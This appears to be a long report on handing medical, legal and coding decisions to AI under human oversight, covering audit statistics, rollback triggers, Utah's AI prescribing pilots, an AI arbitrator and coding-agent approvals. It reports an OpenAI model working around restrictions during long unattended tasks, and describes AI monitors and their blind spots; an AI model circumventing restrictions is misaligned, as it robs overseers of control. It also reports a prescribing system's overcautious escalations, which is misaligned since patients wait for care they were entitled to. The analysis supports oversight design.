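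FDA's discussion paper describes three ways to monitor a device in use, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. The manufacturer could repeat the original tests on a schedule and after any change to the model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real cases, and software could check performance against preset limits to detect a decline. Repeating the tests costs little and quickly reveals a changed model, but it reveals little about new kinds of patients, which clinicians can notice if they review a large enough sample of real cases.

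### How much an audit can find

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a month and 1% of them are wrong. If an auditor reads a random sample of *n* decisions, the chance that it contains at least one error is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ

A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of containing any error, and a 10% sample about 63%. The auditor then has to notice it. If she recognises 60% of the errors she reads, the chances are lower:

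| Decisions read each month | Chance that the sample contains an error | Chance that the auditor notices one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 40% | 26% |
| 100 (10%) | 63% | 45% |
| 300 (30%) | 95% | 84% |

With a 5% sample, nearly three in four audits would find no errors in a month when ten patients received the wrong decision. A clean audit of this size therefore provides almost no reassurance, though a clinic could easily present it as a good result.

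It is harder still to tell whether a system is getting worse. Suppose the clinic audits 100 decisions a month, catches every error among them, and investigates whenever it finds three or more. At the usual error rate of 1%, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 8% of months. If the rate doubled to 2%, the clinic would investigate in only about 32% of months, and there would be roughly a 31% chance of no investigation in the first three months. Investigating at two errors would catch the change sooner but cause many more false alarms.

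The clinic can find more errors in the same hours by focusing part of its audit on cases where errors are likely. If 200 of the 1,000 decisions concern patients with kidney disease and contain eight of the ten errors, a random sample of 50 from that group has about an 87% chance of including at least one error. But the clinic still needs a random sample of the other decisions, because a targeted audit covers only the cases where somebody already expects errors.

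### What should trigger a rollback?

A deployer should write its triggers before launch, when nobody has a bad result to explain away. Some events are serious enough to act on at once, such as severe harm to a patient or a hard stop that failed. Errors that are individually less serious need a trigger based on their rate, which brings the false alarms just described. Utah has written triggers into its prescribing agreements.

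Losing the ability to monitor the system should also be a trigger for taking back control. If the only auditor is on leave for a month or the logs have stopped recording, the clinic can no longer tell whether the system is working properly.

A rollback can be limited to part of the system's work. After a cluster of errors with one drug, the clinic could return that drug to prospective review and let the system continue handling the others. It should do this only once it understands the cause, because an error in how the system accounts for kidney disease, for example, may affect several drugs. Until then, the broader rollback is safer. The person on duty also needs the authority to order a rollback without asking the vendor or waiting for a committee.

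### Drift and the vendor's new model

Drift is a change in a system's performance over time, often when nobody has decided to change anything. The clinic may start to treat older patients, or a new guideline may make last year's correct answer wrong. Patients may also learn which answer sends them to a physician and stop giving it. The system's record could then look better even as its decisions got worse.

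Rules triggered by deliberate changes can miss drift. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that current US quality rules require device manufacturers to verify a released product again when its design changes, but a generative system's performance may slip without any distinct change. In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Many such devices on the US market had mainly passed tests on old data or fixed benchmarks, and the agency said these tests were not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions (Medical Device Network, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*).

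When a vendor replaces the model, the change is larger and more sudden. A thousand supervised renewals are evidence about one combination of model, instructions, data sources and safety rules. With a new model, the clinic has a different system, even though the name is the same.

A new model can harm more patients than the old one even if it makes fewer errors on average. Suppose the old model made ten errors a month, all of them wrong doses that a hard stop caught, while the new one makes only five, but these are overlooked pregnancies, which nothing catches. The vendor can truthfully advertise half as many errors, even though more of them now reach patients.

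Wu and colleagues found that further training can also make a model worse at its task. They trained one model on 1,920 examples from their own clinical safety set, and without supervision it then broke the rules more often on three tests, by 13 to 38 percentage points, mainly because it had stopped producing answers in the required format. On another benchmark, a trained version broke the rules about half as often as the original. Knowing only that a model had been updated was therefore not enough to predict whether violations would rise or fall. The fixed checks kept violations near zero throughout, as long as the software could withhold an output.

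A deployer can ask for a contract that keeps the model version fixed for a stated period and requires notice of any change. It can also test for unannounced changes. In 2024, Innolitics proposed to the FDA that a manufacturer repeat the same performance test every night to detect whether a cloud vendor had altered its model. This seems well worth doing, but a fixed test cannot detect changes in the patients, so it cannot replace audits of real cases.

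### Planning changes in advance

FDA can already approve some changes to a device before they happen, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer first applies to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

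For a renewal system that FDA regulated as a device, a plan might cover adding a fifth blood-pressure drug. Before seeing any results, the company would commit to testing the new version on 2,000 past cases, with a limit on serious errors and a separate pass mark for patients with kidney disease. If the version failed, the company could not use it.

These plans are established for AI devices in general. The first appeared in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA issued its initial guidance in December 2024 and the current version in August 2025, the National Law Review reports. The plans suit changes that a manufacturer can describe in advance, such as retraining its own model on more data, but a model that another company has not yet released is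 much harder to describe.

FDA has not settled how to deal with that. According to Arnold & Porter, the options it is considering range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA's permission before the change, with change control plans in between. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is explicitly neither guidance nor policy, and comments are open until 19 October 2026. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the priorities FDA listed on 1 October for the coming year include a final version of its January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their life and a first draft of guidance on generative AI. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. Until then, a clinic can put the same commitments into its contract with the vendor, which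 would also cover software that FDA does not regulate.

FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy, supports this, arguing that a study done before launch covers one version of the device and one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. It also acknowledges that the exchange would save manufacturers money. Lenz notes that FDA has long allowed a similar trade on paper but has been reluctant to make it.

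That reluctance seems justified for rare, serious errors. If one decision in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a clinic that makes 1,000 decisions a month and audits 10% of them will wait ten months on average for such an error to appear in its sample. By then, the errors will have affected about ten patients. A large offline test could have found the same weakness before any patient was treated.

### Using a second model as monitor

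A second language model could read every decision, which would take too much of the physicians' time at any clinic. Suppose it flags 70% of the errors and 5% of the correct decisions. In a month with 1,000 decisions and ten errors, it would flag seven errors and about 50 correct decisions. A physician could read all 57 in under two hours. If she read 57 randomly chosen decisions instead, she would probably find one error or none.

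This makes an automated monitor very attractive, provided it catches errors the first model makes. Both models may miss the same error if they learned from similar text or read the same incomplete summary. Using a model from a different vendor and giving it the original record should help, but it may still make some of the same mistakes. The clinic also has to keep auditing a random sample of the decisions the monitor passed. Otherwise the three errors it missed will never appear in the figures, and the monitor will seem perfect.

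Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA is asking whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help with monitoring, and how to evaluate them. Innolitics has suggested that specialists audit an AI grader against an acceptance rate above 95%, with a second model checking the first. The human audit is the valuable part of that proposal, because the second model would also need checking.

A clinic could first test the monitor on planted errors, as it would test a physician. A fixed rule is preferable for anything it can check, such as a maximum dose, because it gives the same answer every time. The model is more useful for what rules handle badly, such as a patient's remark that doesn't fit the rest of her record.

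### A pause and a partial return

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a model and later restored part of its access. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had been using the new model internally for tasks that could run unattended for very long periods. The model sometimes worked around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

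OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, let users see more of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that follows the whole session, can pause it, and alerts the user. OpenAI then reran some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were of low severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

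The order of events is worth copying, particularly replaying the original failures before restoring access. The evidence is weaker, because OpenAI judged its own model, used what it described as a small set of replays, and noted that they could not reproduce the original sessions exactly. A clinic that restores a system after a rollback should also ask for a fresh gate with new cases, since the developer may have fixed only the failures it knew about.

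OpenAI's staff could also presumably do without an experimental model for a while. Most deployers lack this advantage. A clinic's patients, for example, still run out of tablets while its model is offline.

### Having people to hand back to

A rollback to prospective review creates work immediately. The clinic with 10,000 renewals a month again needs more than 330 hours of physicians' time each month. If it has kept only enough physicians to audit 5% of renewals, which takes about 17 hours, it needs roughly twenty times the reviewing hours it has.

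About 330 new requests arrive each day, and the remaining physicians can review about 17. After eight days they would have reviewed fewer than half of the first day's requests, and more than 2,500 requests would be waiting. Patients who had eight tablets left when they applied would be running out. The physicians may also be slower or worse at reviewing requests than before if their skills have faded.

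The clinic cannot count on hiring help at short notice. A fault in a widely used model could force many clinics to roll back on the same day, and they would all be trying to hire the same physicians. Returning to an older version of the software might avoid the need for extra physicians, but only if the vendor still offers that version and it lacks the same fault.

A cautious clinic would plan its rollback around the staff it can call on. If it can find 100 hours of review a month, it can take back about 3,000 renewals, so it should decide beforehand which 3,000 are the most dangerous and what will happen to the rest. Having physicians continue to handle some renewals for practice also keeps them on the payroll. The clinic should rehearse the rollback for a day or two while nothing is wrong, to check whether the rota, passwords and software still work.

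All of this uses up some of the time the handover was supposed to save, so managers will be tempted to cut it after a year with few problems. A manager without a reserve will hesitate to order a rollback even when the trigger has clearly been met, because stopping the system might leave more patients without medicine than its errors would harm.

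## What happened when Utah began to hand prescribing to AI?

In October 2025, Utah agreed to let an AI system renew prescriptions in three phases, with less physician review in each. A year later, nothing in the state's published account of the programme indicated that any drug had moved past the first phase, in which a physician approves every renewal. Utah therefore has some evidence of how often physicians agree with the system, but it cannot yet know how patients fare without that approval.

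The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with human physicians for $39. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first AI to prescribe routine refills legally. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board wanted the pilot suspended, but officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every refill, according to the department's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The two descriptions fit different phases of the programme, and this reason for refusing a suspension no longer applies once phase two begins.

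### A promise not to enforce the rules

Utah used a regulatory mitigation agreement for Doctronic instead of changing its prescribing law. The *Utah Code* defines this as an agreement that lets a participant use AI despite a law or rule that might otherwise prevent it. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates these agreements, but the agency that regulates the profession must also sign them. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

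The agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published still has "Draft" in its title, but all three parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. For twelve months, the Division promises not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic, including the rule against acting without a licence. It also promises not to discipline the physicians named on the renewals merely for relying on the system, as long as they do not deal directly with the patient. The agreement also exempts the AI from the requirement in Utah's telehealth law that providers keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

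Federal law, privacy law and the patient's right to sue stay in force. The promise covers only the listed drugs and the procedure Doctronic described in its proposal. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time, without giving a reason.

### From a photograph to a prescription

Take the patient with eight blood-pressure tablets left, and suppose that they are lisinopril, which is on Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs. Under the agreement, her request goes through five steps:

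1. She opens a free account, and an outside identity service confirms who she is.
2. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, the dose and the prescriber's details, and checks that the name matches hers.
3. The system queries Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes her case to a physician licensed in Utah.
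4. It asks her about her health and her medicines.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

A patient whose label is too smudged to read gets an email address for technical support instead of having her case escalated. She can still ask for a human physician at any point.

The questions in the fourth step cover eight subjects: the exact drug and dose, the condition it treats, whether it is working, side effects, interactions with other medicines, recent changes in health (including any laboratory tests that were due), allergies, and symptoms. None of the questions mentions pregnancy by name, though one about new medical events might bring it up. The omission matters for this patient because lisinopril can injure a foetus. Legion Health and Nolla Health, two companies that signed agreements later, are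 required to block pregnant patients or escalate their cases.

The system is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician. A second language model reviews every conversation for errors, though it has the same limits as any such monitor.

### Three phases and a stricter first gate

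Under Doctronic's signed agreement, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second phase, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, physicians check 5 to 10% of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases each quarter and assess the whole system once a year. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, which would be far less review than the agreement requires.

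The physician is in the loop in phase one but not in phase three. Phase two is harder to classify because the agreement sets no deadline for the retrospective review. The Utah Department of Commerce told the licensing board that the review would come "soon after" the prescription. A physician who reads the case within an hour may still be able to cancel the prescription, but by the following week the patient is probably taking the tablets.

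Doctronic has to report benchmarks in each phase. In phase one they are the share of eligible requests the system approves, the rate at which physicians agree with it, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds speed and patient satisfaction. The agreement sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a numeric agreement rate as the usual condition for lighter review, but in Doctronic's case the office decides whether the results are good enough.

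The state has since made it harder for the pilot to move to phase two. According to the office, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, although the signed agreement sets the threshold in patients, who may each have several prescriptions. Now each group of medications advances separately, after pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. If the groups match the agreement's drug classes, of which there are at least nine, Doctronic needs at least 2,250 filled prescriptions to move its whole list to phase two.

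The new rule is a substantial improvement. Under the old one, 250 uneventful renewals of cholesterol tablets and allergy sprays could have moved blood thinners to the next stage as well. But the groups may still be too broad. The cardiovascular class alone contains more than 30 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average about seven per drug. In practice, a few common drugs would probably make up most of the total, and some of the others might advance untested.

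### The first five months

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports from Doctronic and no report of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of its reported disagreements with physicians worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought ordinary users were well protected.

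The state published its first figures in May 2026. According to TechTarget, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

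The figures are easier to interpret as counts. In 1,000 requests with the same percentages, the results would be roughly these:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| System escalates | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The system and the physicians would renew almost the same number of prescriptions, 720 and 742 respectively, but their decisions differ for 152 patients. Overall agreement is about 85%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.61. This level of agreement is respectable but less impressive than the 91% figure.

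The 65 patients in the first row matter most for the handover. In phase two, their prescriptions would reach the pharmacy before any physician had asked for the missing information. In the pilot, a second physician reviewed such cases and often sided with the system, which is how the state arrived at its 97% figure. By that count, about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests would still go out even though two physicians wanted more information. Some of the 22 would be harmless, but the published percentages cannot show how many.

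The state has a reasonable defence. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for the licensing board, reports that physicians agree with the system as often as they agree with one another. If so, many of the disagreements may reflect ordinary differences in medical judgement. But the slides give no figures for either rate, and the second physicians saw only the disputed recommendations, so their reviews can't establish how often two physicians agree in general.

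Press accounts of the results also leave out the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the system would have recommended 180 renewals, and the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 86% and 94%. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information its system had gathered. These limitations make the figures a weak basis for removing the physician, though they don't suggest that the system is dangerous.

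The state also has little evidence that patients benefit. At the launch, it promised to track whether they took their medicines more regularly, along with safety, satisfaction and cost. The office later explained that it had left most measures of benefit to later phases, when it would know more about safety. This is partly reasonable because patients in phase one still wait for a physician, so they can't yet experience the main advantage of removing that step. But it also means Utah will have to begin the handover before it can find out whether it is worthwhile.

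### Caution and the incentive to reduce it

When the system escalates a case, Doctronic arranges a telehealth appointment with a physician. This takes some of the patient's time, as well as physician time that the programme was supposed to save. In its data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), the state nevertheless calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. It would like to see less overcaution eventually but does not consider this urgent.

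Doctronic may want to move faster. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overcautious decisions. Suppose the tuned system approved all 87 patients in the table who had been escalated unnecessarily, but also 20 of the 193 whom physicians thought it had been right to escalate. Its approval rate would rise from 72% to almost 83%, which would look like progress on one of the agreement's benchmarks. The office says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but using the approval rate as a benchmark works against that aim.

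The 91% also describes the cautious version, so a bolder one should have to earn its own figure.

### What the system cannot see

Doctronic's system has only the patient's answers and a record of what pharmacies dispensed, while a physician who knows the patient may have years of test results and notes. In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said a full record might also show new kidney disease, a recent pregnancy, a diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, or a drug that a hospital stopped but whose prescription still looks active. The office conceded that this information matters most in treating long-term illness, which is the purpose of the pilot.

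The office considered requiring either access to the record or a free telehealth appointment. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of the two on their first or second visit, and note the reason if they declined.

The office mainly argued that a strict rule would shut out the people the pilot might help most. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so many of them may have no useful record to retrieve. The office also compared Doctronic with ordinary practice. Utah's pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of many medicines without the prescriber's authorisation, and physicians covering for colleagues often approve renewals from a queue after a brief look. The comparison is fair within limits, because a patient who avoids the AI may get a hurried review from a physician who doesn't know them, not the attention of a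 family doctor.

The office gave two other, weaker reasons why a compulsory record would add little. The first was that physicians review prescriptions in phase one, but the handover is designed to end that review. The second was that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, and up-to-date laboratory values for anyone renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting.

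The safeguards for individual drugs are the best part of the memorandum. Before each refill of those three anti-clotting drugs, the system would have to ask about unusual bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting medicines and planned procedures. A yes to any question would send the patient to a physician, and even patients who answered no to everything would need a physician's visit after about 90 days. The system could never renew a short course of steroids by itself. These rules base the need for human involvement on the risks of each drug, which is more precise than applying one level of caution to the whole list.

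The office also wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, off the list. The state has since removed it, along with butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets. The slides for the board also list stronger record requirements and a clearer process for certain drugs, but not the exact terms.

### Other criticisms and the state's replies

In a March 2026 commentary, Michelle Mello questioned the evidence as well as warning about scope creep. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), her criticisms were that the state knew little about the system's performance before the launch and had no plan for an independent evaluation. The first criticism still stands, because results gathered after the launch cannot justify the decision to start. On the second, the state has since published a summary of results, begun an independent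 evaluation and recruited a group of outside advisers that includes Mello.

She also warned that patients could lose useful contact with their physicians. Physicians often let a prescription expire so that the patient has to come in, and they use the visit to check other things. Doctronic's agreement limits how many refills a patient can get before seeing a clinician, but it does not specify the limit. A video visit meets the requirement, so a patient could comply for years without an in-person blood pressure check.

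The agreement makes scope creep fairly easy. The office's director can amend Doctronic's procedure in writing after consulting the Division, with no requirement for a new trial or public comment first. The amendments the office has announced so far have made the rules stricter, but the director could also relax them. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, has told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add diabetes drugs and the injectable medicines that the company left out at first. Injections carry some risks that tablets do not, so 250 tablet renewals cannot test for them.

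In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine specialists and medical students, wrote to the licensing board to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Doctronic's patients would lose some of that oversight in each phase, so the disagreement is about more than the pilot's details.

The role of the FDA remains unsettled. States regulate the practice of medicine, but software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can also count as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. The law firm Dinsmore notes in *The Chatbot Will See You Now* that the agency has sometimes deferred to the states on conduct that state law permits. Utah replies that its agreements waive only state rules and do not interfere with federal authority. This is true, but it does not settle whether the FDA should have reviewed the system before patients used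 it. The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal approval, and Utah's promise would not protect the company if the FDA decided that the system needed approval.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah had already signed a narrower agreement with Legion Health, whose system renews maintenance drugs for depression and anxiety. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines from that pilot. The system must escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

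On 5 October 2026 the state announced three more pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. August AI's system renews prescriptions for stable adults, much like Doctronic's, and also screens the patients for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness uses questionnaire answers to assign a diagnosis code for pelvic-floor problems, such as incontinence after childbirth, then drafts an exercise plan. Licensed physical therapists review these plans at first.

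Nolla Health's pilot is the largest step because its system can prescribe for a patient whom no physician has yet diagnosed. The system examines a scan of the patient's face and chooses a treatment for mild or moderate acne. It has to get the diagnosis and the first choice of drug right, whereas in a renewal a person has already decided that the patient should have the drug.

The state has tried to compensate for this by choosing a condition in which mistakes do less harm. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told KPCW that acne is common and comparatively low-risk (*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). The system can prescribe only topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and not hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug taken by mouth. It must stop if a patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne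 or impaired organs.

The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* quotes Nolla's founder, Luis Wenus, as announcing that "Our AI can now make that prescribing decision itself". But two physicians must still approve every prescription during a first stage of four weeks and at least 100 patients, according to Nolla's agreement, which the article cites.

The three companies with published thresholds or review quotas face quite different tests:

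| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renewal of about 190 drugs | Renewal of psychiatric maintenance drugs | First prescription for acne |
| Review before sending | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | At least 100 patients, two physicians each |
| Agreement required | No figure | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
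| Review after sending | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Weekly review by physicians |
| Final stage | Monthly audit of 5–10% | Monthly random sample | Monthly audit of at least 10% |

The acne system makes the most difficult decision, yet its pass mark is lower than Legion's. This is plausibly because two good dermatologists may choose different creams for the same patient, whereas most renewals have a fairly obvious answer. Requiring 99% agreement could therefore fail a sound acne system. The requirement for two physicians also makes it harder for one tired reviewer to approve a mistake.

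The samples are small, though. If physicians agreed with exactly 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 90%. A record of no missed hard stops is even less informative, because most patients will never trigger one. If ten of the first 100 patients should have been blocked and the system blocked all ten, it might still miss about a quarter of such patients in the long run. The office's FAQ refers to "hundreds of cases" before a pilot can advance, which would be a better test than 100. Testers could also invent as many patients as they need with conditions that should trigger a hard stop, such as pregnancy, and the office says that independent auditors will stress-test the guardrails.

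Nolla's terms for taking back control are much firmer than Doctronic's. Nolla must report any severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure to the state within 24 hours, and any of these immediately returns every prescription to physician review. Doctronic's signed agreement has no automatic rollback. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem or end the agreement. The state has few options between those two, although the director could add a rollback rule by amendment.

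Even a firm rollback rule only works if physicians are available to take over. Utah also signed agreements in October with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, two large health systems that will test AI tools and report their findings. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain told KPCW that up to 40% of the people who provide healthcare today will have retired by 2035. He meant this as an argument for AI, and it is a good one, but those retirements would also leave fewer people to take over after a rollback.

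### The end of Doctronic's first year

Doctronic's twelve-month term ended around 24 October 2026. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to a year. The company had to request it at least 30 days before the term ended, and the office had to decide within the term. The office's FAQ now mentions up to two extensions and cites a different section of the Utah Code, so the law may have changed since the agreement was signed.

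It is unclear whether Doctronic got an extension. As of 24 October, the FAQ described any continuation as a decision the office had yet to make and listed no medication group in phase two. Without an extension, the Division's promise lapses and the ordinary rules apply again.

Even a full year's extension would leave little time. Each group would need to reach 250 prescriptions and get the office's approval, and then physicians would have to review decisions for another 1,000 patients before monthly audits could begin. For less common drugs, the agreement could easily expire before the system had sent a prescription by itself.

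## How far has the handover gone in other sectors?

Programmers have handed over more control to AI than arbitrators or bank staff. In arbitration and in at least one retail bank, a person still approves what the model proposes. Many programmers no longer approve each action their coding agents take, and in August 2026 a major developer made an automated check the default instead. This change began with users loosening their own settings, rather than with planned phases like those of Utah's prescribing pilots. They had been doing so for months before anyone published a test of how useful their approval was.

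### An arbitrator who signs the model's draft

In arbitration, two sides let a neutral person decide their dispute privately instead of going to court. The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit that runs such cases, began offering an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The system handles construction disputes between two parties who agree to argue in writing. According to The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction decisions.

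Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a model drafts decisions for a human arbitrator to review. Suppose a subcontractor wants $60,000 for a brick wall, and the contractor refuses to pay because the wall leans. Both upload their arguments, invoices and photographs. The model summarises the material, and each side can comment on the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, the decision on who owes what. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. She is in the loop because the award doesn't bind the parties until she signs it.

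The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the model as mainly "an analytical and summarizing tool", but under the rules the parties consent to have it make "a preliminary decision". The rules' description is more accurate, because a draft that awards the subcontractor $60,000 is already a decision in the subcontractor's favor. The arbitrator can correct the model's analysis of the issues before the model writes the award, but she never has to record her own view of the wall first.

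The human reviewer has little time, because the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, and the association extends this only in unusual circumstances. Her pay comes out of a flat $2,500 filing cost that also covers administration, which limits how many hours she can be expected to spend rereading. The AI selects her from the association's roster. She must disclose any conflict of interest, and if a party objects to her for bias or lack of diligence, the association removes her and the AI picks someone else. These are real safeguards, but it is still odd for a system to choose its own reviewer, and the rules do not describe how it chooses.

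It is hard to tell how well any of this works. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI arbitrator had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Yet the association's page cites "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution and cost savings of at least 35%. The National Law Review attributes the same figures to early testing, which fits better with the lack of awards.

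The figures for speed also disagree. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports the association's claim that cases can take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%. But the deadlines in the rules add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, without counting extensions, a counterclaim or the comment stage. The association may be counting from a later point or assuming that the parties file early. The model can do little to shorten a case when a contractor waits until the last day.

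None of these figures would show whether the awards are right. To show that, the association could report how often arbitrators change the draft, and how often a second arbitrator who has not seen the draft reaches the same result. The parties cannot work out either rate themselves because they see only the final award.

The association plans to use the system more widely while keeping the human arbitrator. In 2025 it promised to add other industries and higher-value claims after testing, but did not say what results the tests must achieve (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*). Bloomberg Government reports that the association expects to include consumer and employment cases eventually. The current rules already cover any two-party dispute on its platform, so many of these cases would not require a rule change. Dechert's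 *Arbitration* (2026) notes that the association considers the tool unsuitable, for now, for cases with live witnesses or complex factual issues. An arbitrator who has five days for a construction case may also need longer for a disputed dismissal.

A related product already works without an arbitrator. The Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in March, gives one party a simulated decision based on the same reasoning. The decision is not binding, but if the subcontractor sees a simulated loss and settles for $10,000, the model has affected the outcome without an arbitrator reading its draft.

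### How programmers stopped approving

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files, runs commands and tests the results. By default, it originally required the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

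Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users who had completed about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a sign that people stop checking each action beforehand and start watching for problems. If so, many experienced users have moved from a human-in-the-loop role to a human-on-the-loop one.

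That may be right, but interruptions don't always indicate careful supervision. When Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to supply context or correct something in only about 3% of turns. This figure doesn't measure how many mistakes they miss.

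Experience may not fully explain the increase in automatic approval either. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the study five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to trust the agent from the start.

The agent's longest stretches of work also grew. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 in January, then declined somewhat. The growth was smooth across new model releases, so better models alone probably don't explain it. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be a reason for a programmer with good tests to give them more, but how long an agent runs doesn't justify doing so when a deployer has no reliable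 way to find errors.

Among Anthropic's business customers, people were less involved in more complex work. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of the agent's tool uses on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, so people are more likely to reduce their involvement as the work becomes harder to check. Claude classified these cases, and Anthropic could not see any human review that took place later in a customer's own system.

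Claude Code also sometimes stopped to ask a question, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is a useful form of escalation, but the agent may not stop at the right moments, and it can only ask about problems it has recognised.

### Replacing approval with an automated check

In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a separate program called a classifier sorts the agent's actions into safe and risky, and tries to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user.

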